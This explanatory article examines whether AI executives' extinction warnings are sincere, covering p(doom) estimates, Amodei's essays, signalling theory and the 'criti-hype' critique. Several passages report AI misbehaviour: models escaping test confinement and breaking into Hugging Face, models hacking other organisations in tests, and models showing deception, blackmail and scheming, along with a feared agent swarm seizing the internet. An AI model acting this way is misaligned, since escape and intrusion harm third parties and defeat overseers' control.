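# AI companies' warnings of human extinction and whether they are believed

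## What AI company leaders have said about human extinction

Several leaders of the top artificial intelligence companies say publicly that their technology could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. They also raise and spend record sums to build it. The fear is older than their companies, and ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) recounts two early warnings. The British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans. Within a decade, Norbert Wiener, another mathematician, warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that nobody would be able to stop them. Unlike Turing and Wiener, the people behind today's best-known warnings have AI products to sell.

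### Terms and companies

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. A speaker who uses the term may mean only one of these. Humanity could lose control without going extinct if, for example, people lived for centuries under machines, or under a dictator armed with machines, with no way to overrule them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes superintelligence as AI that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in The Independent's *What is superintelligence?*). Journalists often use the word more loosely. For example, The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) applies it to the point at which AI's capabilities exceed human intelligence by any amount. Artificial general intelligence,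 or AGI, is a related and vaguer term for AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. A misaligned system has different aims, and if it is capable enough to act on them, it can be dangerous without being hostile to anyone.

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude. He founded the company in 2021 with his sister Daniela and others. Demis Hassabis led Google DeepMind until August 2026, when Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced a change of leadership in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis now chairs Google DeepMind and is chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent, while Koray Kavukcuoglu runs Google DeepMind day to day, according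 to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI, Meta and Microsoft compete with these three companies. Nvidia designs the chips that much of the industry depends on.

### From a conference stage to a joint statement

Altman made his most quoted remark before OpenAI existed. In early June 2015, when he was head of the start-up funder Y Combinator, he told Airbnb executive Mike Curtis in an on-stage interview at Airbnb's Open Air conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that great companies would appear before then. *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* (Weinberger, 2015) reported that version the same day. Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* gives a longer one, in which AI will "sort of" lead to the end of the world and the great companies are "created with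 serious machine learning".

Taken literally, "probably most likely" puts the odds of the end of the world above one half, higher than any figure given by the executives quoted below. Altman probably did not mean it literally. Tom's Guide reads the sentence as an acknowledgement that a powerful technology brings both danger and reward, and the tone of a stage interview partly supports that reading. But he was at least partly serious. In the same conversation he said that if he were President Obama he would commit "maybe $100 billion" to AI safety research, and that he had just invested in a company doing such research. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, pointed out that the $100 billion was roughly 10,000 times the size of the research grant programme of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks.

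A blog post that Altman wrote the same year is better evidence of his considered view. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* he called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. In his account, the machine wipes people out without hating them, much as people wash bacteria off their hands, because it is pursuing some other goal and most goals can make use of resources that humans are using. He added that programs often reach their goals in ways their programmers did not predict, which is a simple form of the alignment problem. He thought it hard to hold a strong opinion on whether such machines were ten or a hundred years away. Calling AI the "greatest threat" doesn't give the odds of extinction,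 since a person can think AI the most likely cause and still think extinction unlikely. The repost *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts machine intelligence* notes that these views predate the founding of OpenAI.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for efforts to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority", along with efforts against other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three rival companies signed it, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), other executives from their companies and from Google and Microsoft also signed, as did academic scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award,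 the highest prize in computing.

This is the plainest reference to extinction that all three chief executives have signed, but it commits them to little. It gives no probability or date and includes no demands on the signatories' companies. An open letter in March 2023 had gone much further, calling for a voluntary six-month pause in AI development. Musk signed that letter, but *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reported that executives from the major AI companies did not support it.

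### What the percentages refer to

Some leaders have since given numerical estimates of the danger. Researchers call such an estimate p(doom), for "probability of doom", though "doom" has no agreed meaning. The September 2026 Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gathers the best-known figures. The table lists Amodei's and Musk's estimates alongside those of two scientists who specifically referred to extinction.

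| Speaker | Figure | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2025) | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Up to 20% | "The risk", in a passage about extinction | None reported |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | None reported |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment researcher at Anthropic (2026) | Over 10% | Human extinction | The next decade |

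Amodei's number is the largest and the one that readers most easily misread. Extinction is one way for things to go really badly, and there are others, such as a lasting dictatorship or a war that most people survive. If P stands for probability, all that follows from his remark is

P(extinction) ≤ P(things go really, really badly) = 25%.

Amodei's 25 per cent estimate was for a very bad outcome, which is consistent with an extinction risk of 1 per cent or 24 per cent. A headline that gives his "chance of extinction" as 25 per cent therefore attributes to him a claim he did not make, and probably an exaggerated one. However, anyone who puts the risk of extinction above 10 per cent must also put the chance of a very bad outcome above 10 per cent.

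It is harder to tell what outcome Musk's figure refers to, because Axios lists it straight after Hinton's estimate of extinction without quoting Musk. The missing time periods also matter, because a 15 per cent chance within ten years is far more alarming than the same chance over the whole of the future, and a figure without a period could mean either.

These estimates cannot be based on a record of past cases, as engineers' estimates of an aircraft part's failure rate can. Axios explains that inside a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas outsiders hear a safety alarm. Both readings can be fair, because even if the figure is little more than a guess, it is alarming that the person giving it cannot rule out catastrophe with more than 90 per cent confidence.

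### Amodei's essay of January 2026

On 26 January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words, on his personal website. It is the longest statement by any of these executives. He writes that "Humanity needs to wake up" and presents the essay as an attempt to jolt people awake.

He is concerned about what he calls "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million such geniuses appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. He lists five dangers. The country might have hostile aims of its own. Terrorists might use it to cause mass destruction. A dictator or a company might use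 it to seize power. It might wreck the labour market merely by competing in it. Rapid change might also destabilise societies in unforeseen ways. Mass unemployment is not an existential risk in the sense defined above, so even this essay is only partly about extinction.

Amodei disagrees both with people who think AI cannot turn against humans and with people who think such a catastrophe is inevitable. The first group argues that developers train their models to do as they are told. Amodei replies that models have already shown deception, blackmail and scheming in tests, and that training a model is closer to growing something than to building it. The second group argues that power helps with almost any goal, so a model that learns to achieve many different goals will learn to seek power and eventually take it from humans. Amodei thinks this mistakes "a vague conceptual argument about high-level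 incentives" for proof. He says real models inherit a jumble of humanlike motives from the text they learn from and do not pursue one narrow goal.

He thinks a weaker claim is more robust, namely that models behave strangely for many reasons, that some of this behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that more capable models will do more damage with it. A model might, for instance, imitate the rebellious machines in the science fiction it was trained on, or conclude that humanity deserves to die for the way it treats animals. He rejects the idea that existential risk from AI is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", but calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening". He writes that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully.

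That is very different from "probably most likely", and news coverage dropped some of the hedging. Amodei wrote in the essay that powerful AI could be one to two years away, but could also be "considerably further out". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributed to him a "strong belief" that the country of geniuses would arrive within a year or two. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, likewise wrote in *Fortune* that Amodei expected AI as capable as all humans within two years. People who rely on the news coverage alone are therefore judging a somewhat stronger warning than the one he gave.

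### September 2026

The next round of warnings followed a summer of accidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their confined environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. Days later Anthropic reported that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests. In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

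Amodei published a second essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on Saturday 12 September. He urged the industry to slow down and warned that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave safeguards more time. Day (2026), in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*, quotes his judgement that a swarm as misaligned as the one in the OpenAI incident, but more capable, "could have caused catastrophic damage".

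Amodei's rivals agreed in public within about a day. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had been discussing the same subject for weeks, and that the pace of development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Musk replied, "Dario is right." Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reported that Hassabis thought the details needed refining but that the "direction is correct". None of these remarks mentions extinction. A swarm that seized the internet would be a disaster and perhaps a step towards permanent loss of control, but it is a different event from the extinction described in the 2023 statement. The executives who agreed with Amodei were not endorsing any estimate of the chance of human extinction.

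The leaders of Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft have mostly not talked in this way, so these four men do not speak for the whole industry. The Center for AI Safety noted at the time that none of Meta's leaders had signed the 2023 statement. Some Microsoft executives did sign it.

### The puzzle

According to Axios, when Coxon resigned, Anthropic was weeks away from a planned stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. People don't usually hurry to build a product they believe may kill everyone, or announce such a danger when they have the product to sell. Either one of these expectations is wrong here, or the speakers are in an unusual position that explains why they both give the warning and build the product.

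A warning is sincere if the speaker believes it, even if it is false, and self-serving if it benefits the speaker. A warning can be one without the other, or both. Kahn thought Amodei's January essay was in many ways a marketing message, but immediately added that this did not make Amodei insincere.

An executive's honesty or financial interest does not settle whether a warning of extinction is true. Executives may sincerely believe a warning and be mistaken about the technology, or may repeat it to raise the share price and happen to be right. Humanity's survival would not fully settle the question either, because someone who put the risk at 10 per cent would still expect humanity to survive nine times out of ten.

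## How a listener can judge a warning from someone with a stake in it

Few people who hear an executive warn of extinction can check the technical case, and nobody can see what the executive privately believes. Listeners can still ask what the executive would have said if the danger were small, or if the executive did not believe in it. Economists have modeled this question since the 1970s, and psychologists have tested how people answer it.

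### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without giving anything up, so someone who doesn't believe it can make it too. In economic theory such statements can still be informative, although people often use the phrase to mean that they are worthless. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender whose message goes to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. They found that the message can carry information even though the sender is free to lie, and that it carries more when the two want similar things.

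The message will usually be vague, however. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender divides the range of possible facts into bands and in effect reports only which band contains the truth. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies errors in the original proof of this theorem and proves it correctly.

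A small example shows where the vagueness comes from. Suppose the true danger is a number between 0 and 1, and the public considers every value equally likely. The public wants its caution to match the danger. An executive knows the danger but wants the public's caution to be 0.1 higher, perhaps because fear brings in business. If the public took exact figures at face value, the executive would report a danger of 0.3 as 0.4. The public would learn to subtract 0.1, the executive would add more to compensate, and exact figures would stop meaning anything.

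A cruder message survives. Let the executive say only "low" or "high", with the line between them at x. The public answers "low" with the middle of the lower band, x/2, and "high" with the middle of the upper band, (1 + x)/2. An executive who sees a danger of exactly x must have no preference between the two messages, so the caution that executive wants, x + 0.1, must lie halfway between the two answers:

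x + 0.1 = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = 0.3.

With the dividing line at 0.3, the executive has no reason to say "high" when the danger is below it or "low" when the danger is above it. The public learns which side of 0.3 the danger is on, but can't tell a danger of 0.35 from one of 0.95. If the executive wanted 0.25 or more of extra caution, no dividing line would keep the executive honest, and the message would carry no information.

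The extinction statement of May 2023 gives no probability or date. It is about as vague as this model predicts, although any text that rival companies must agree on tends to be vague. The bigger difficulty in applying the model to AI is that it assumes the public knows how the executive's goals differ from its own, while people disagree about whether AI executives gain or lose from public fear.

### Costly signals

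If talk is unreliable, a listener can look at what speakers do. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked what else can convey information when people have little incentive to report the truth. His main example is hiring. Some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer can't tell them apart before hiring. Applicants can acquire education, which in this example doesn't make them more productive. The time, effort and money needed to acquire an amount y of education add up to y for the less productive applicants and only y/2 for the more productive ones. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else.

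If the employer sets the education bar at y*, a less productive applicant ends up with 2 − y* by meeting it and 1 by skipping the education, so skipping it is better whenever y* is above 1. A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − y*/2 by meeting the bar and also gets 1 by skipping the education, so meeting the bar is better whenever y* is below 2. With any bar between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants are therefore better off getting the education. At a bar of 1.5, for instance, the less productive would get 0.5 with the education and the more productive would get 1.25, while both would get 1 without it.

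The signal works because education costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing, however expensive it was. A costly act is therefore a signal of belief only if someone who did not hold the belief would not find it worth doing.

Suppose two AI companies each consider delaying a new model for safety tests, at a cost of $100 million in lost sales. One believes the model could cause a catastrophe, and the other thinks it is harmless. The first has more reason to delay, because it expects the tests to lower the risk of catastrophe. But if the delay also earned $150 million worth of goodwill from customers and regulators, both companies would delay, and an observer could not tell them apart. A sacrifice that a company makes without publicity is therefore better evidence of its beliefs, because it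 earns less goodwill. Spence noted that people who acquire an education need not think of themselves as signalling, and a company's act can likewise reveal its beliefs even if the company doesn't intend it to.

He also pointed out that an attribute can indicate how well someone fits some jobs but not others. Likewise, heavy spending on safety research may show that a company fears embarrassing or unreliable products without showing that it fears extinction.

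Spence set aside speakers who return to the market repeatedly, since they can build a reputation for accuracy. AI executives do return, so inaccurate warnings can do some harm to their reputations. A forecaster who names a date loses credibility if it passes without the predicted event. Amodei took some of this risk by naming a period in his September 2026 warning about a swarm of AI agents, although he said only what might happen. An executive who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent and gives no period takes almost none, because ordinary events would not prove the figure wrong.

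### Speaking against one's own interest

Most people more readily believe someone who speaks against their own interest, and psychologists have studied this rule of thumb. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people statements in which either a criminal or a prosecutor argued for stronger or weaker law enforcement. The criminal was unconvincing when he argued for weaker law enforcement, which would have suited him, but very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement. Rozenberg Quarterly's *being human chapter 8 persuasion* also describes this result.

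Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken refined the idea in 1978 by separating two reasons for distrusting a speaker. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the experiment. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk polluting the river permanently. The researchers described the dispute so that participants began with no strong opinion. Participants then read part of a campaign speech in which a lawyer running for mayor took the environmental side.

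The speech favoured the environment in every version, but the researchers told participants different things about the lawyer's background and audience. Some learned that he had worked with environmental interests, and others that he had worked with industry. Some learned that he was addressing company workers, and others that he was addressing environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

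When a lawyer had an environmental background, participants had reason to suspect a knowledge bias, meaning that his experience had distorted his view of the facts. They thought he was sincere, but that did not convince them he was right, and he persuaded them less than a lawyer from industry who took the same position. When a lawyer told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, participants had reason to suspect a reporting bias, meaning that he was unwilling to say what he really thought. They judged him insincere, rated his position relatively invalid and were not persuaded.

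Both kinds of bias could affect an AI executive. Someone who has spent years among colleagues who expect AI to transform the world may overestimate its power, which would be a knowledge bias. An executive who adjusts a warning to suit investors, employees or lawmakers has a reporting bias. Altman may have done this. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an end to the race to superintelligence, contrasts his 2015 blog post with his appearance before Congress in 2023. According to the page, he told Congress about concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity, but left out the threat to humanity's existence. He signed the extinction statement the same year, so he probably hadn't changed his mind. If he did adjust his words to his audience, he played down the danger,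 while people who accuse the companies of hype would expect him to exaggerate it.

Later work also supports treating honesty and bias as separate. Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020), in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, suggested that some earlier researchers had confused the two, and set out to show that people can consider a source biased without considering it untrustworthy. Listeners also look for motives when a speaker asks for nothing. *Controversy matters*, an article about scientists who take public positions, describes an experiment in which people thought a climate scientist intended to persuade them even when the scientist only reported recent findings, and thought so more strongly when the scientist argued for a solution.

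Wood listed many studies in which speakers who defied expectations seemed more honest and persuaded more people, but noted that the effect did not always appear. In one 1968 study, speakers who said what listeners expected lost a little credibility but were still as persuasive as speakers the listeners knew nothing about. Wood also expected the effect to fail when a message was very far from what listeners already thought, because they would then attribute it to bias, whoever the speaker was. Many people find human extinction by AI outlandish, so an executive might gain little credibility with them by admitting the risk.

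A more basic limit is that the experiments measured whom people believed, and people can misjudge a speaker's interests. For example, a criminal whose rivals were about to go on trial might have had good reason to argue for stronger law enforcement.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much depends on the speaker's interest. Suppose a listener thinks an AI company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere about extinction. Sincere companies give public warnings with probability 0.8. Insincere ones do so with probability 0.4, because warnings put off some customers. These figures, like all the others in this example, are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. When the company issues a warning, the probability that it is sincere becomes

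P(sincere | warning) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67.

The warning has raised the probability that the company is sincere from 50 to 67 per cent. If warnings help to sell the product, insincere companies might give them as often as sincere ones, with probability 0.8. The two terms in the denominator would then be equal, and the probability of sincerity would stay at 50 per cent. If warnings sold the product so well that insincere companies gave them more often than sincere ones, a warning would count slightly against the speaker's sincerity.

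An expensive step can be far more informative. If sincere companies take it with probability 0.3 and insincere ones with probability 0.03, a listener who initially thinks a company is 50 per cent likely to be sincere should raise that to 91 per cent when the company takes the step. The table gives the same calculations for a sceptic who starts at 10 per cent, and adds the case of a company that does not take the step.

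| What the listener observes | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Sincerity, starting from 50% | Sincerity, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning that hurts sales | 0.8 | 0.4 | 67% | 18% |
| A warning that helps sales | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 10% |
| A costly act | 0.3 | 0.03 | 91% | 53% |
| No costly act | 0.7 | 0.97 | 42% | 7% |

The sceptic still doubts the company after a warning that hurts sales, and is only just persuaded by the costly act. Two people can therefore watch the same company and disagree about its honesty without either making a mistake. In the bottom row, where the company never takes the costly step, the estimate falls only from 50 to 42 per cent, because most sincere companies in this example never take it either. A company's failure to make sacrifices is strong evidence of insincerity only if a sincere company would very probably have made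 them.

The first two rows differ only in the speaker's interest. An extinction warning is some evidence of sincerity if it hurts the company, but it may be none if it helps. People disagree about which it does. A warning could frighten customers, bring strict laws and give plaintiffs something to quote in court. It could also advertise the power of the product, attract investors and staff, and lead to rules that burden smaller competitors. The same warning may hurt a company with one audience and help it with another.

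### How a warning can be both sincere and self-serving

The calculation separates sincere companies from insincere ones, but an honest company can also profit from its warning. In the simplest case, this is a coincidence. For example, a locksmith who warns customers about burglars may be both right and sincere, and will also sell more locks.

The leaders of AI companies could all be sincere and still, as a group, overestimate the technology, because people with lower estimates went into other work. Someone who thinks AI is only modestly useful is unlikely to start a company that spends billions of dollars on it, or to persuade investors to fund one. The people who end up in charge will therefore tend to think AI is enormously powerful, which gives them more reason to think it is dangerous.

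A third route is motivated reasoning, the habit of examining unwelcome evidence more strictly than welcome evidence and so reaching the conclusion one would like to be true. An executive with two safety reports might accept the reassuring one after a quick read and send the worrying one back for more tests. Each decision could be defensible by itself, but after many of them the executive would have a knowledge bias, a distorted view formed without telling any lies.

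Motivated reasoning is a poor explanation for the bare claim that AI could cause extinction, because few people want to believe that everyone is going to die. It better explains the belief that AI is immensely powerful, dangerous enough to need careful developers, and manageable enough for those developers to carry on. Anyone who runs an AI company has reason to want all of that to be true. In January 2026, Amodei held a similar position, that misalignment is a real risk but the odds are good if people act carefully. An impartial person could reach the same position from the evidence, so its convenience doesn't show how he arrived at it.

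Costly acts also help somewhat with this problem. A belief stops being convenient when it requires sacrifices, so a company that keeps to its warning when doing so loses money, or an employee who gives up a well-paid job over it, is less likely to hold the belief for comfort. But the sacrifice is evidence of conviction, not accuracy, since people have given up a great deal for beliefs that turned out to be false.

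### Why motive does not settle truth

If an AI company would warn of extinction whether or not the danger existed, its warning is no evidence either way, and a listener who ignores it should go back to whatever estimate the other evidence supports. Some critics go further and argue that the danger is imaginary because AI companies profit from talk of extinction. That doesn't follow, just as showing that a witness was paid is a reason to disregard the testimony but doesn't prove it false.

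*If Anyone Builds It* says, "If discussing danger is profitable, that doesn't affect whether the danger is real," and adds that the same is true if discussing it is unprofitable. It argues that finding out whether superintelligence would be dangerous requires studying the technology, not the schemes of executives. It also says that researchers with no company to promote, including its authors, gave such warnings years before the companies existed. Corporate hype can't explain those early warnings, though that does not make them correct. The authors are campaigners with a book to promote, but that stake doesn't refute their case, just as owning shares wouldn't refute an executive's.

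They concede that asking whether executives can raise money by talking about danger tells us "a little" about how far to trust those executives. For people who can follow the technical arguments, motive may matter no more than that, since an argument's strength doesn't depend on who makes it. Most voters and legislators can't follow those arguments, so they have to rely on testimony, and its value depends on whether the speaker knows the facts and is willing to report them.

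A driver whose mechanic says the brakes are failing faces the same problem. What the mechanic would earn from the repair doesn't affect whether the brakes are worn, so a driver who can inspect them doesn't need to consider the mechanic's motives. A driver who can't would be wise to ask someone who won't be doing the repair.

A listener can seek a second opinion on AI from people who have less to gain from the companies' success, such as academic scientists. The scientists who signed the 2023 statement gave one. But companies test their most capable models before anyone outside can use them, so outsiders often know less about those models than the employees who build them. Trusting only people with no stake therefore means missing some of what insiders know, but anyone who relies on insiders has to allow for what they stand to gain.

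## The charge that warnings advertise the product

Many critics think AI executives' warnings of human extinction help sell their products. They argue that only an extraordinarily powerful product could end humanity, and that customers want powerful products. Some of these critics accuse the executives of intending the warnings as advertising, while others think the executives may fully believe the warnings, which increase sales anyway.

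### The argument step by step

According to this argument, a system that could destroy civilisation must be very capable, so a business that hears the warning may conclude that the system can also do its office work. Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, wrote in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". He expects such a pitch from an industry with enormous costs and a still speculative business model, because only a technology of unmatched power could justify what investors have put into it.

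The press then repeats the message free of charge. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull The Plug, Jones (2026) complains that journalists pass on percentages from AI insiders and seldom ask for evidence. Jones writes that other companies would pay a high price for a tenth of the coverage.

Finally, warnings make a company look like a responsible builder. A company that talks about a danger seems to understand it, which gives worried customers a reason to choose it over a careless rival. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that both companies used Jacob Coxon's resignation to highlight their safety work and present themselves as cautious market leaders.

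Warnings of extinction could plausibly advertise AI, but they are not certain to. Many dangerous things, such as a virus that could kill billions of people, are of no use to customers. Danger is better evidence of usefulness in AI, because the systems that executives fear would be dangerous partly through their skill at planning and programming, which businesses would pay for. But the warnings mostly concern future systems, and the most frightening part is that those systems may not do what their users want, which a buyer could fairly regard as a defect.

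Free coverage can also be hostile. News reports in January 2026 did drop some of Amodei's hedging, much as Jones would expect. But in September, ABC News opened its report by asking what the executives had to gain, and Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, wrote that predictions of disaster generate press and impress investors. It was also a hard time for the companies to look responsible, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both just admitted that their models had broken into other organisations.

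### From criti-hype to the sales pitch

The idea is older than ChatGPT. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in an essay called "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype". He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A critic who believes a company's boasts about its product and warns of terrible results helps to spread those boasts. By this definition, the critic need not work for the company. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode about the essay, connected the idea to people with something to sell, and Jones now uses the word for exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology.

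Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023) that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, kept voicing fear of AI in public because it suited the company's marketing. Merchant was writing in the week that Musk and others signed the letter calling for a pause, and Altman had said he was "a little bit scared" of what he was building. Merchant wrote that fear made people curious enough to try the product and made other companies worry about being left behind. He thought the effect on companies mattered more for revenue, because he doubted that OpenAI would earn most of its income from individuals paying $20 a month.

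*Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?* (Hendrix, 2023) introduced Merchant as a writer who had spent years studying an earlier era of automation, and Merchant's column draws on that kind of history. Merchant cited the historian David Noble, who studied the automation of factories in the 1970s and 1980s. Managers bought the machines largely because they feared missing out on something their competitors were sure to adopt.

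Much of this evidence, however, is about jobs. One of Merchant's main examples is a paper by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, which estimated that language models could affect at least half the tasks in about 19 per cent of jobs. A manager who reads that estimate learns directly that the software can do office work, which a warning of extinction only implies. Fear of being outcompeted may well sell automation even if fear of extinction does not.

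Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the May 2023 extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in the Popular Science article *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called it a form of bluffing, but told the magazine, "They mean well. Most of them."

By 2026 some prominent versions of the charge no longer assumed bad faith. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), does not doubt that Coxon and the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger believe what they say. He thinks the danger is a fantasy because he believes language models have no goals of their own. Coxon had insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Serazio replied that the risks can be real and that a warning can be both alarm and advertising, "intentional or not".

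Serazio's version therefore claims only that the warnings are self-serving. It could be true even if every executive is honest and the danger is real, because it depends on how customers react. The accusation of a deliberate plan is easier to check. If executives use warnings of extinction to sell AI, the companies with the most AI to sell should talk about extinction most, and increasingly as they grow.

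### Which companies warn

In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (Lovely, 2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely noted that nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and that all had done very well in the two years since ChatGPT appeared. Nvidia's value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion. He reasoned that if talk of extinction served these companies, their leaders should be among those promoting it most. He compared what the leaders had said and found that Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech firm who had said explicitly that AI posed an existential risk.

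Most of the others dismissed the danger or avoided the subject. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. In 2023, an interviewer asked Apple's Tim Cook about extinction, and he called for regulation without answering the question. Sundar Pichai of Google came closer to a warning. He told an interviewer that same year that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology.

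The table pairs some of the statements in Lovely's comparison with what the same people said in September 2026. Huang's forecast comes from *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026), and the other September statements come from *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026).

| Executive | By December 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | Had warned loudly for over a decade | Agreed with Amodei's call to slow down |
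| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Warned in 2015, but expected the "best world ever" by 2023 | Wanted development to go slower than it could |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Published a long essay on AI's benefits in 2024 | Called for a coordinated slowdown |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | "Not at all worried" about AGI arriving (2023) | Welcomed "deliberate pacing", but not under the control of a few companies |
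| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid (2016) | Rejected a coordinated slowdown |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Said he had never worried about the technology (2023) | Put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0% |

The big companies are less united in playing down the danger than they were in 2024, because Nadella has noticeably changed his position and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has backed Amodei. Meta and Nvidia have hardly changed their positions.

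A defender of the charge could reply that Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have other products to sell, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on what people think AI will become. On that reading, the companies that most need people to expect a lot from AI also warn about it the most. But Nvidia also depends heavily on AI, and Huang has called the warnings "irresponsible". He suspects the people who give them of "ulterior reasons", although he told CBS that he didn't know what their motives were.

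Huang isn't neutral, since a slowdown could cut demand for his chips. Dina (2026) noted in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang had said only weeks before his 0% remark that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two remarks are compatible, because a company can lose control of a system without the world ending. The 0% remark came after Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down.

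The companies that warn of extinction would behave in much the same way if they sincerely believed the warnings. Lovely thinks the founders of the leading AI companies had long believed that the technology had almost unlimited benefits and dangers, so OpenAI and Anthropic warning more than Amazon is weak evidence of a marketing plan. Amazon and Microsoft's relative silence is stronger evidence against one, because they also sell AI to businesses and would have had every reason to copy the warnings if extinction were a good sales pitch.

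At least one of these companies seems to have considered such talk harmful. Lovely, citing Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, writes that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that the sudden push into AI by companies like Facebook would harm the world.

### Whether warnings soften as companies grow

Lovely also found that the leaders who had once warned most clearly were becoming more cheerful. Altman's warnings in 2015 were among the starkest. But shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His blog post "The Intelligence Age", published in September 2024, didn't mention extinction, and the only specific downside it named was job disruption. A month later Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", a 14,000-word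 essay on how good the world could become with AI, partly in response to his reputation as a "doomer".

This is the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were marketing, since both companies had far more to sell in 2024 than in their early days. Lovely attributes the change to pressure from investors and lawyers and, above all, to the prospect of regulation, which gave executives reasons to sound reassuring. He allows that their views may simply have changed. Either way, the evidence is limited to two men, over a period in which many other things happened.

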